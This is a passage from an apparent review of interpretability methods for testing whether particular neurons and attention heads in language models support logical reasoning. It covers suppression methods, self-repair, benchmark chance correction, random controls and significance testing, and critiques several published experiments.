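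Normalisation, the rescaling step before the final scores, may account for 30% of this repair. Suppressing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the remaining signals grow. This part of the repair happens without any other component taking over the suppressed head's function.

Rushing and Nanda also found late feed-forward neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier component adds. Suppose neuron P adds 1.0 to the score of "valid", and a later neuron N responds by subtracting 0.7. Suppressing P also removes the subtraction, so the score drops by just 0.3. This drop equals P's net effect and understates only how much P writes to the residual stream. If the score instead drops by 0.3 because a backup adds 0.7 only after P is suppressed, the drop understates P's normal role, since P supplies the full 1.0 in the normal run.

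Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly cancellation that was there from the start. They studied four models that judged factual statements true or false, and found that one or two feed-forward neurons carried 53% to 57% of the right verdict's lead over the wrong one. They then moved these core neurons in steps from their normal values towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At each step they measured the contributions of later neurons and other components. If backups switched on only after a failure, their contributions should stay flat and then rise. Instead, most followed a nearly straight line:

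contribution = c + γd

Here d is 1 at the core neuron's normal value, −1 at its value on the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. The constants c and γ are specific to each component. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they supported the right verdict more as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of d predicted the components' contributions at two intermediate values fairly well.

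This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task. Gong and colleagues' backup heads were also already active before the suppression, and they responded more strongly as more of the main heads were removed. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may not be typical. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

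None of these experiments used logic problems, so their repair rates may not apply to logical reasoning. But the experiments do show that a small drop in accuracy after suppressing a neuron is poor evidence that the neuron is not involved in the task.

One remedy is to suppress components together. At the threshold of 0.5, suppressing one neuron changes nothing while the other is working, but flips the answer once the other is gone. Gong and colleagues use this contrast to find backups:

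growth = effect of suppressing a component after the main set is gone − its effect in the intact model

Ranking heads by growth separated GPT-2 small's known backup heads from its other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score computed on the intact model alone. This method requires the main set to be known already. Testing every pair of feed-forward neurons in Llama-2-7B instead would involve about 62 billion combinations, not counting larger groups.

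### Relative to task, model, subset and values

A neuron can be necessary for some items but not for others. Suppose the test at threshold 0.5 also included valid items on which only the first premise supports the conclusion, so that the first neuron has the value 1 and the second has the value 0. With the first neuron suppressed, the model would fail those items, but it would still pass the items where both neurons normally have the value 1.

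The choice of altered problem limits what replacing activations can show, just as it limits selection. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can't locate the components that make the answer a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country.

Results may not carry over from one model to another, even within a family. *A Implies B* describes attention heads in Gemma-2-27B that respond to "and" and "or" and strongly affect the answer. These heads have no clear equivalent in Gemma-2-9B. The difference may come from the task rather than model size, since the larger model had to solve problems with both words and the smaller one only problems with "or".

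A claim that a subset of neurons is necessary or sufficient is informative only if the subset is small and an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would not give the same result. Size matters because suppressing every neuron would almost certainly destroy logical reasoning, and retaining every neuron preserves it. In the example with the threshold at 0.5, the pair is necessary although neither neuron is necessary on its own. A single neuron can also have a large effect without being necessary. In Llama-3-8B, Ahmad and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation with its value from the opposite statement, and the right verdict's average lead fell by 53% but remained positive.

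Finally, the result depends on the values that researchers put in place of the originals. A value copied from another input may be incompatible with the rest of the computation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so a failed restoration doesn't prove that the neuron lacks the relevant information. Zero can be an extreme value too. The quantity d from Ahmad and colleagues' formula measures how extreme:

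d = (new value − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's values on the two matched inputs. For a neuron at 0.8 on one input and −0.2 on the other, the midpoint is 0.3. Setting the neuron to 0.3 gives d = 0 and removes the signal that distinguishes the inputs, while setting it to zero gives d = −0.6 and inserts 60% of the opposite signal. For a neuron at 3.0 and 2.5, setting it to zero gives d = −11, far outside the range from −1 to 1 in which Ahmad and colleagues' linear relationships held.

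## How a change in logical accuracy is measured

Researchers usually report the effect of an intervention as a change in accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. To interpret a fall from 90% to 70%, readers need to know how often a guess would succeed on that benchmark and what the model writes when it doesn't give the right answer.

### The benchmarks

The table has one item for each common type of logic test. The PrOntoQA item is shortened from one in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment* by Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), and the syllogism fills in a template by Kean and Boix-Adsera. The other four are made up to illustrate the format.

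| Benchmark | Item | Right answer | Options | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Polly is an impus. Impuses are shumpuses, shumpuses are numpuses, numpuses are zumpuses, and no zumpus is opaque. Is Polly opaque? | false | 2 | 50% |
| ProofWriter (open world) | Anne is kind. Kind people are calm. Is Anne tall? | unknown | 3 | 33% |
| FOLIO | Every painting in the gallery is on loan or belongs to the city. No painting on loan is for sale. "Harbour" hangs in the gallery and is for sale. Does it belong to the city? | true | 3 | 33% |
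| LogiQA | Sales rose after a shop put up a new sign, so the owner credits the sign. Which of four facts most weakens this? | A rival shop closed that week. | 4 | 25% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects (here cut to three) | The red book is left of the blue one. The green book is on the far right. Which is leftmost? | red | 7 | 14% |
| Synthetic syllogisms | Every time the shelf whistles, the coin glows. The coin does not glow. So the shelf does not whistle. | valid | 2 | 50% |

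A program generates the PrOntoQA and ProofWriter problems, while experts wrote those in FOLIO. ProofWriter's open-world version labels a statement "unknown" if the premises neither prove nor refute it. The closed-world version labels such a statement "false", which leaves only two answers and raises chance accuracy to 50%. LogiQA is the least pure test of logic, since *LogicTrack* (2026) describes it as multiple-choice reading comprehension over short passages.

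*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that the proofs in PrOntoQA need only modus ponens, applied several times. Tulchinskii and colleagues therefore also use PrOntoQA-OOD, an extended version with six rules of inference.

Several of these tests are easy for current models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* rates the saturation of PrOntoQA and FOLIO as high, and *Prove What You Can* (2026) uses PrOntoQA only to check that a new method does no harm, because strong prompting nearly solves it. Making the problems longer isn't simple. According to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), the released PrOntoQA data stops at four or five steps, and the program that generates it can't produce longer problems because it has only 17 category names.

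Intervention studies need access to activations, so they mostly use smaller open models, which score lower. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which scored 86% on one-step modus ponens problems in PrOntoQA-OOD but only 58% on two-step problems with all six rules.

The effect of changing activations can be hard to measure when the intact model's accuracy is near 100% or near chance. Amplification can't raise accuracy much from 99%, and suppression can't lower it much from 51% on a two-way test, where guessing gives 50%. Suppression can still show a large effect when intact accuracy is high, as when Kean and Boix-Adsera reduced syllogism accuracy from 99% to 51%. But a small effect may not show up, because a model that strongly favours the right answer may still choose it after suppression weakens that preference.

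Some researchers test only on problems that the unmodified model solves. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, kept the 326 logic problems that all nine of their models answered correctly, then edited the models' written reasoning rather than their activations. Accuracy on problems chosen this way starts at 100%, so an intervention can lower it but not raise it. If the model samples its answers at random, accuracy will also fall without any intervention, because some of the original correct answers were lucky. The fair comparison is therefore with a second run of the unmodified model.

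### Correcting for chance

The usual correction expresses what is left of the model's ability as a share of its original lead over guessing:

score = (accuracy after intervention − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means accuracy did not fall, and a score of 0 means it fell to chance. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a two-choice test, the score is (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.5, so the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. The same fall on a four-choice test gives 0.45 / 0.65, or about 0.69.

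The correction also matters when comparing models on the same test. On Kean and Boix-Adsera's version of PrOntoQA, Qwen3-8B has an intact accuracy of 73.6% and Gemma-4-12B has 98.9%. A loss of five percentage points would leave Qwen with a score of 0.79 and Gemma with 0.90.

Dividing by a small lead over guessing magnifies noise. Qwen scores 54% on a two-way pattern-completion task in the style of Raven's matrices, which is only four points above chance. With 256 items, sampling error alone is about three points, so Kean and Boix-Adsera rightly decline to interpret this result. They also discard Qwen's 50% on two-digit multiplication, but treating that task like the Raven-style one seems wrong. A model that has to write out a product will almost never guess it correctly, so chance is near zero and a score of 50% has plenty of room to rise or fall.

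Chance accuracy can be higher than one divided by the number of options. *Prove What You Can* keeps FOLIO's natural mix of labels, and on an unbalanced set, a model that always gives the most common answer scores above 33%. That higher score is the safer value for chance in the formula.

### A shortcut in PrOntoQA

A rule that uses no logical reasoning can also score well on a benchmark. Kean and Boix-Adsera found this in an earlier version of their PrOntoQA task, where every question whose right answer was "false" asked about a category that the premises never mentioned. A rule that answered "true" if the category's name appeared in the premises, and "false" otherwise, scored 800 out of 800.

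In the rebuilt version, every category in a question also appears in the premises. In one item, the premises are that all grixes are tromps, all trants are tromps and Nate is a lemp, and the question is whether Nate is a grix. The word "grix" appears in the premises, but it doesn't follow that Nate is one. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8% on the old build and 73.6% on the new one. Qwen may have used the shortcut on the old build, or the new false items may simply be harder, but the old score was clearly not evidence of deduction.

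Such a flaw would mislead an intervention study. Neurons that detect a repeated word would be necessary for high accuracy on the old build, and a researcher would mistake them for neurons that perform deduction. Before testing any model, researchers can check with little effort whether a few crude rules answer the items correctly. These rules could use the presence of a word, the number of negations or the length of the problem.

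### Random neurons as a control

Disturbing any large set of neurons can lower accuracy. *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens* gives an example from arithmetic. Adding noise to the selected neurons lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy from 16.8% to 4.5%, a loss of 12.3 points, while adding noise to an equal number of random neurons lowered it by 5.5 points. Over 40% of the 12.3-point loss may therefore be unrelated to which neurons the researchers selected.

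A random control should at least have the same number of neurons as the selected set, and this is the only match Tang and colleagues report for their random control in mathematics. Most of their selected neurons are in the middle and later layers, with the largest group in the final layer, whereas neurons chosen at random from the whole model would be spread about evenly across layers. Activation size also matters, because changing a neuron's activation from 3 to zero removes 150 times as much of its output vector as changing it from 0.02 to zero. A stricter control would match each selected neuron with a random one from the same layer that has a similar average activation size and output vector length.

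Comparing against one random draw isn't enough, since some draws lower accuracy more than others. Tulchinskii and colleagues drew random attention heads seven times and reported the spread. On one-step modus ponens, suppressing their ten best heads lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 81.4%. Suppressing ten random heads lowered it to 84.7% on average, with a spread of 2.1 points, so the difference between the best and random heads could easily be luck. When they added one irrelevant premise, accuracy was 73.4% with the best heads suppressed and averaged 83.8% with random heads suppressed, with a spread of 2.0 points. This difference is much harder to attribute to luck.

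The number of random sets drawn limits how strong the evidence can be. If the selected set were no different from a random one, the probability that it would do more damage than all R random sets is 1/(R + 1). With seven draws that is 12.5%, and with the three draws in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* by Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) it is 25%. Reaching 5% takes 19 draws. Researchers can get stronger evidence from fewer draws by measuring how far the damage from the selected set lies from the damage from the random ones, but they must then make an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

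### Other tasks, other labels and other words

To check whether an intervention affects logic in particular, researchers also test it on tasks that require little or no logic. Nguyen and colleagues use MMLU, a large quiz on school and professional subjects. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024), which scales parameters that matter for mathematics, uses MMLU and a reading test called RACE, and plots the mathematical and non-mathematical results against each other with 95% intervals. Kean and Boix-Adsera use a broader set of tasks, including recalling words from a list, telling English sentences from nonsense, and naming the ink colour of a colour word.

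The control tasks should be about as sensitive to general damage as the logic task. Suppose an intervention lowers the chance of getting any reasoning step right from 99% to 97%, whatever the subject. Accuracy would fall by two points on a quiz whose questions each take one step, but from 90% to 74% on logic problems that take ten steps, all of which must be right. The damage would look specific to logic even though it is general. A long arithmetic or code-tracing task would be a better control here than a quiz.

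Fluency needs its own measure. A common one is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each actual next token)

A perplexity of 13 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Kean and Boix-Adsera instead compare the probabilities of every possible next token before and after the intervention, on passages from Wikipedia. This comparison also detects changes that leave the most likely next token the same.

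Researchers must test on different items from the ones they used to select neurons. Tulchinskii and colleagues selected heads on 600 problems, half true and half false, and tested them on at least 1,000 others. Kean and Boix-Adsera also held back three entire sentence patterns out of 14, such as "the set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts". An effect that also appears on these patterns doesn't depend on one way of phrasing a conditional.

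Changing the answer labels can expose neurons that only help to produce a particular symbol. Qwen3-8B does about equally well on two-way MMLU questions with the labels 1 and 2 (80.5%) and with A and B (79.9%). But when Kean and Boix-Adsera suppressed their logic directions in the last layer they examined, accuracy with 1 and 2 fell to zero, while accuracy with A and B didn't change. The contrast was smaller in Gemma. They varied the labels on factual questions. A more direct test would vary them on the logic items as well, or let 1 mean "invalid" and 2 "valid".

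Invented words prevent a model from judging an argument by how plausible it sounds. A model that relied on plausibility would reject the valid argument that penguins can fly because all birds can fly and penguins are birds. But invented words tend to be split into more tokens than real words, which might make the premises harder to keep track of. *LogicTrack* includes a test from the 2026 SemEval competition that was designed to separate the content of syllogisms from their form in several languages.

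### Wrong reasoning and broken output

An automatic marker counts an answer as wrong whether the model reasoned badly or the answer is unreadable, missing or cut off. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, where they searched for the smallest set of units whose suppression would severely damage a model's ability to use language. Suppressing four units in Llama-3.2-3B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 380,000. Giving every token in the model's vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of only about 128,000.

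The four units appear to be outputs of W_down rather than neurons in the usual sense. Suppressing the ten top-ranked units in the hidden layer raised perplexity only from 13.5 to 16.5, but suppressing 1,000 raised it to 498.

In three larger models, similar interventions reduced accuracy to exactly zero on seven benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. A score of zero therefore indicates that the models no longer gave usable answers, and it does not measure their scientific reasoning.

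Scores below chance are a useful warning in general. On a balanced two-way test, a model that guesses but fails to give a usable answer on a share b of the items has an expected accuracy of

accuracy = (1 − b) × 0.5

If half of the answers are unusable, accuracy is about 25%. When Nguyen and colleagues suppressed about 3% of the attention heads in phi-4, accuracy fell to 44.6% on PrOntoQA and 29.2% on ProofWriter. They think the model reasoned incorrectly and then guessed at random, but still answered in the right format. This is plausible, but both figures are a little below chance, so some answers may also have been unusable. On their own synthetic problems, they checked each reasoning step, which is more informative because a model rarely guesses a whole step correctly.

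An accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the format survived, however. Take two invented interventions on 200 two-way items:

| | Right | Wrong but readable | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| Intervention A | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Intervention B | 100 | 12 | 88 |

Interventions A and B both lower accuracy to 50%, a chance-corrected score of 0, so only the separate counts show how their effects differ. The model guesses after A, but after B it is right on 89% of the items it answers, so its reasoning may be nearly undamaged, unless those happen to be the easy items.

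Truncation is harder to notice because the text is readable up to the point where it stops. Qin and colleagues allowed 50 tokens per answer on GPQA Diamond. One of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, normally writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It scored 18.7% before any intervention, which is worse than guessing, probably because the limit cut off many of its answers.

An intervention can also make a chain of thought longer. Von Recum and colleagues found that inserting noise or false statements into a model's reasoning could more than triple its length, although the model usually recovered. If changes to activations do the same, a length limit that suits the intact model could cut off the modified one before it answers, and the unfinished answer could be counted as wrong. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) allows the model 25 steps on ProofWriter and instructs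 it in the prompt to give its best judgement if it hasn't finished by then. This yields more usable answers, but some will be guesses.

### Counting gained and lost items

The model attempts the same items with and without the intervention, so the results come in pairs. The exact version of McNemar's test uses only the items whose result changed, because the rest don't show the direction of the change. If the intervention had no real effect on accuracy, each changed item would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

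Suppose that out of 200 items, an amplification gains 12 and loses 4. The net gain is 8 items, or 4 accuracy points. The probability of at least 12 heads in 16 tosses is

(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.038

The terms in the bracket count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally large loss, gives a p-value of about 0.077. Chance alone would produce a net change this large in about one experiment in 13, which is too often to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

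The same 4 points can be strong or weak evidence:

| Gained | Lost | Net change | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | +4 points | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | +4 points | 0.077 |
| 40 | 32 | +4 points | about 0.4 |

At least six answers must change, all in the same direction, for p to fall below 0.05. Dong and colleagues had 15 AIME problems left for their probe, so six changed answers would shift accuracy by 40 percentage points.

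The test treats the items as independent, which synthetic items often aren't. Kean and Boix-Adsera's 10,720 syllogisms come from 14 sentence patterns, and an intervention that disrupts how the model handles one pattern may change hundreds of answers together. Counting gains and losses per pattern is more cautious. A low p-value shows only that accuracy changed, and intervening on random neurons might change it as much. To check this, researchers can use the same test to compare the intervention with the random control instead of the intact model.

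### Trying many settings

Researchers usually vary the number of neurons and the strength of the change, and often report the best combination. Tang and colleagues tried selection thresholds from 1.13 to 1.17 and amplification factors from 1.05 to 1.25. *Math Neurosurgery* multiplies its selected parameters by 1.025 in one Llama model and by 1.01 in another.

Testing five subset sizes at four strengths gives 20 settings. If none had an effect and the results were independent, the probability that at least one would reach p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Neighbouring settings tend to give similar results, so the true probability is lower, but still well above 5%.

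The gain measured for the best setting is also, on average, larger than its true gain. When 16 of 200 answers change at random, the net change has a standard deviation of 4 items, or 2 percentage points. The best of 20 independent settings would then show a gain of about 3.7 points by luck alone, almost as much as the 4 points in the example.

Dividing the significance threshold by the number of settings (0.05 / 20 = 0.0025) keeps false positives rare but can miss real effects. Choosing the setting on one set of items and testing it once on another is usually better. Plotting all the settings also helps, because a gain that rises and falls smoothly with strength is more believable than a single peak among flat results.

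## Suppressing neurons and the loss of accuracy

Researchers suppress a neuron by replacing its activation with another value, and their choice of value can determine whether accuracy falls at all.

### Zero, mean and resampled suppression

The simplest way to suppress a neuron is to set its activation to 0 at every token position and let the rest of the model run as usual. Mean suppression instead replaces the activation with the neuron's average over a set of reference texts. Resampled suppression replaces it with the neuron's activation on another text chosen at random. Because the text is chosen at random, this value carries no information about the problem the model is solving.

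All three methods remove the same information but replace it with different values. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the original information. Spoofing is the harm caused by the inserted value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may combine with the remaining signals in a way that never occurred in training.

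An invented neuron shows how much this can matter. Suppose its value a is 3 on valid arguments and 2 on invalid ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. Other neurons supply some further evidence e, which is 0.3 for valid arguments and −0.3 for invalid ones. The model answers "valid" when

(a − 2.5) + e > 0

| Suppression | Value of a | Sum on valid items | Sum on invalid items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
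| None | 3 or 2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 100% |
| Mean | 2.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 100% |
| Resampled | 3 or 2 at random | 0.8 or −0.2 | 0.2 or −0.8 | 50% |
| Zero | 0 | −2.2 | −2.8 | 50% |

When the neuron's activation is replaced with its mean, the remaining evidence is enough for the model to answer every item correctly, so the neuron is not necessary. Zero is far below the neuron's normal activations, so it acts as overwhelming evidence of invalidity and the model answers "invalid" to every item. A resampled value also outweighs the remaining evidence, so the answer depends on the text the value came from and is right only half the time. A researcher who tried only zeros or resampled values would conclude that the neuron was necessary.

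The average squared change in the neuron's value gives a rough idea of how harsh each method is:

- mean suppression: variance of a
- resampled suppression: 2 × variance of a
- zero suppression: variance of a + (mean of a)²

For the neuron above, the variance is 0.25, and the results are 0.25 for mean suppression, 0.5 for resampling and 6.5 for zeroing. If a neuron's values are centred on zero, zeroing and mean suppression are the same, and resampling changes the values most. If the values always stay far from zero, zeroing changes them most.

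### How much the choice matters in real models

Li and Janson measured spoofing by finding the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's value. They started from the component's mean and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model's predictions were as close as possible to the original ones. No other input-independent value can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing.

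They tried this on whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For the median component, substituting the best constant did 33% as much damage as substituting the mean, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zeroing. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing was therefore an effect of the zeros. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes the same problem in retention experiments, where the researchers had to keep more components to maintain the model's performance when they replaced everything else with zeros.

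Suppressing smaller parts of a model gives different results. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) suppressed a random half of the individual values that attention heads compute and measured how often the model still predicted the next token of ordinary text. They also tried setting each value to its most common level, which they call its peak.

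| Inserted value | Mistral 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60% | 55% |
| Peak | 51% | 45% |
| Mean | 50% | 42% |
| Zero | 48% | 42% |
| Resampled | 18% to 27% | 26% to 30% |

Most of these attention values are centred on zero, which would explain why zero and mean suppression gave such similar results. Resampling was much worse, although Pochinkov and colleagues made it unusually harsh by taking the values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. These results can't be assumed to hold for feed-forward neurons, many of which have averages well away from zero in models whose activation function favours positive values.

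For feed-forward neurons, Li and Subramani (2026) compared zeroing activations with replacing them by their means more directly in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They suppressed selected neurons both ways in five models with up to four billion parameters, on six tasks. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the neurons were selected. With one selection method in Gemma 2 2B, the average loss exceeded that of a random control by 57% of the intact accuracy with zeros and 56% with means. So zeroing doesn't always exaggerate the loss, but an experiment that uses only zeros can't show whether it did.

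### Noise in the neurons for arithmetic

*An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought* (Rai and Yao, 2024) reports an early experiment on reasoning that changed activations without setting them to zero or to a mean. Rai and Yao selected neurons by the words these promote. They collected the neurons that were most active while Llama2-7B worked through word problems, kept those whose output vectors raised the scores of several words from a concept's list (for addition, words such as "sum" and "plus"), and asked GPT-4 whether each neuron stood for that concept. This left 113 neurons, of which 65 promote logical connectors such as "therefore" and the rest promote words for arithmetic operations, equality or calculation.

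Rai and Yao then added random noise to the output vectors, so that neuron i contributed

a_i × (v_i + noise)

The original contribution, a_i v_i, is still in this expression, so the noise masks it but does not strictly suppress it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, accuracy fell from 16.8% to 4.5%, compared with 11.4% for random neurons.

The random-neuron control is weaker than it looks because the activation value multiplies the noise. On the worked examples in the prompt, the selected neurons had an average activation of 2.51, compared with 1.15 for random neurons. If the noise was equally strong for both, the selected neurons added about twice as much of it to the residual stream, which could explain some of the larger loss of accuracy.

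Rai and Yao define a mechanism as necessary if a model can't show the ability without it, but with the selected neurons suppressed, Llama2-7B still solved more than a quarter as many problems as before. Their evidence that the neurons are not sufficient came from a separate comparison of prompts. When they replaced the numerical results in the worked examples with an irrelevant word such as "Dawson", accuracy dropped to 7.58%, yet the selected neurons were active almost as often as before (1,087 times against 1,119). The neurons can therefore be active while the model does badly, but Rai and Yao did no retention test.

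The method also failed on Llama3-8B, a newer model. Adding a little noise to 10 to 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45.23% to below 2%. Rai and Yao suspect that the noise pushed later activations outside their normal range. No selected set of neurons could lower accuracy much further, so the experiment can't distinguish important neurons from unimportant ones in this model.

### Zeroing neurons in competition mathematics

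Tang and colleagues identified the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B that were more active in correct than in incorrect solutions and set their activations to zero. The model then failed almost completely on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark. Zeroing an equal number of random neurons reduced accuracy only slightly.

They present this result as a bar chart for seven branches of mathematics, without figures on the bars. Their other results give the scores with no neurons suppressed, which range from 25.8% in intermediate algebra to 69.8% in algebra and average 47.7%. The chart shows that suppressing the selected neurons reduced accuracy far more than suppressing random ones in every branch, but it isn't precise enough to calculate how much accuracy was left. There is also no way to tell how much the effect would have differed with another random draw of neurons.

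A near-zero score on MATH also doesn't distinguish faulty reasoning from broken output, because the answers are open-ended and even a model that writes normally would score close to zero by guessing. Broken output is a real possibility because the selected neurons are most numerous in the final layer, where zeroing them directly affects the choice of words. Tang and colleagues tested general knowledge and commonsense questions after amplifying the neurons, but they report no such test after suppressing them. The experiment makes it likely that Llama-3.2-3B can't solve these problems without the selected neurons, but it doesn't show what the neurons do.

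In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues suppressed only the neurons that their method had selected for exactly one branch of mathematics. The effects were milder, and the paper gives figures for them. The reported losses must be relative changes, since the loss in counting and probability (54.4%) is greater than the intact model's accuracy there (43.7%). Multiplying each loss by the intact model's accuracy gives the approximate loss in percentage points.

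| Branch | Neurons suppressed | Intact accuracy | Relative loss | Accuracy points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1,580 | 69.8% | 37.5% | 26 |
| Counting and probability | 1,071 | 43.7% | 54.4% | 24 |
| Prealgebra | 604 | 65.0% | 24.3% | 16 |
| Geometry | 4,246 | 36.2% | 30.1% | 11 |
| Precalculus | 2,880 | 30.4% | 24.5% | 7 |
| Intermediate algebra | 492 | 25.8% | 23.2% | 6 |
| Number theory | 278 | 39.3% | 11.0% | 4 |

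In each branch, the model kept between 46% and 89% of its accuracy, so none of these subsets is necessary on its own. The number of neurons doesn't explain the losses well, since geometry has four times as many neurons as counting and probability but a smaller loss. Tang and colleagues conclude that suppressing the neurons for one branch hurts that branch most. This holds for several branches but not all. One of the largest losses, 47.4%, was between algebra and intermediate algebra, which suggests that neurons selected for only one of them still matter for the other. The experiment has no random control.

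### Reasoning and recall

Mathematics problems mix inference with calculation and remembered facts. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues tried to separate inference from memory. They used 30 reasoning tasks and 30 recall tasks. Some of the reasoning tasks were puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from a few translated sentences. Others were small deductions from premises such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "France is in Europe". In the recall tasks, the model had to state a fact, such as the capital of France.

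About a third of the feed-forward neurons differed reliably in activity between recall and reasoning tasks. Those more active during recall were densest around layer 4, and those more active during reasoning were densest around layer 22. A third is far more than one would expect of a specialised subset. A puzzle full of Chickasaw sentences also differs from a short factual question in many ways unrelated to reasoning, and neurons that respond to any of these differences would count as specialised.

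Fartale and colleagues then disabled the components that were selective for reasoning. Accuracy on the reasoning tasks dropped by 14%, while recall hardly changed. Disabling an equally large random set of components lowered reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the components selective for recall had the opposite effect, lowering recall by 15%. But each time they disabled layers, attention heads and neurons together, so the results don't isolate the effect of the neurons.

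The test also used only 30 reasoning tasks, so a loss of 14 accuracy points is about four answers. Even if four answers became wrong and none became right, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.125. Fartale and colleagues write in their abstract that the pattern holds for Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, but all the experiments they describe use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they list Llama and Mistral as future work. Some of their results also don't fit the claim that reasoning happens in later layers. In cross-validation, the only layers consistently selective for reasoning were 1, 2 and 18.

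### Boolean expressions

Few suppression experiments test deduction. Those on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, such as the one by Nguyen and colleagues, suppress attention heads, and Han and colleagues include only a few logic tasks in a much wider comparison. There seems to be no published test of accuracy on PrOntoQA, ProofWriter or FOLIO when only feed-forward neurons are suppressed. The closest is one of Li and Subramani's six tasks, in which the model has to evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)". The model has to apply the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but it doesn't have to read premises in ordinary language or find the relevant ones.

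For each of 1,000 expressions, Li and Subramani scored every neuron by its estimated effect on the answer and took the top 10%. They then kept the neurons that appeared in at least half of these lists, set them to zero and tested the model on 200 other expressions. Their measure compares the result with a random control of the same size:

necessity = (accuracy with random neurons suppressed − accuracy with selected neurons suppressed) / intact accuracy

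Necessity was low for Boolean expressions but clearly above zero for addition and for multiple-choice science questions. Taken at face value, these results mean that the models depend on particular neurons for addition but not for simple logic.

The models' intact accuracy is a good reason to doubt this. With only two possible answers, a guess is right half the time if "true" and "false" are equally common. A model that starts at 57% and ends up guessing loses only seven points. The last column below shows the necessity score each model would get if suppressing the selected neurons reduced it to guessing and suppressing random neurons did not lower its accuracy.

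| Model | Intact accuracy on Boolean expressions | Necessity if reduced to guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 57% | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64% | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 66% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 88% | 0.43 |

On the Boolean task, the score could go higher only if a model stopped answering "true" or "false". On addition, where intact accuracy was between 80% and 100% and a guess is almost never right, it could come close to 1. A low score on the Boolean task is therefore partly a result of how the score is calculated. Dividing by the model's lead over chance would have made the tasks easier to compare, but the result would be noisy when that lead is only seven points. Only Qwen3-4B scores well above chance on the Boolean task.

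The way Li and Subramani built the subsets may also have lowered the score. Across tasks and models, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of about 4% of the neurons selected for any one example. The share was higher for Boolean expressions than for most other tasks, but many of the neurons that contributed to a particular answer could still not have been suppressed.

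Suppressing neurons could have a weak effect because a task depends on attention heads instead. Suppressing the selected neurons left accuracy unchanged on the task of filling in the right name, which depends heavily on attention heads. But for Boolean expressions, necessity was also low when Li and Subramani suppressed whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks instead of neurons.

### Neurons whose suppression raises accuracy

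A neuron can also push a model towards wrong answers, and suppressing it should improve accuracy. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, looked for such neurons with a method called NeuronLLM. Like the method of Chen and colleagues, it uses integrated gradients. But NeuronLLM measures the probability of the right option relative to the three wrong ones, so a neuron doesn't score for merely making all four option letters more likely. It also presents each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and adds up the scores.

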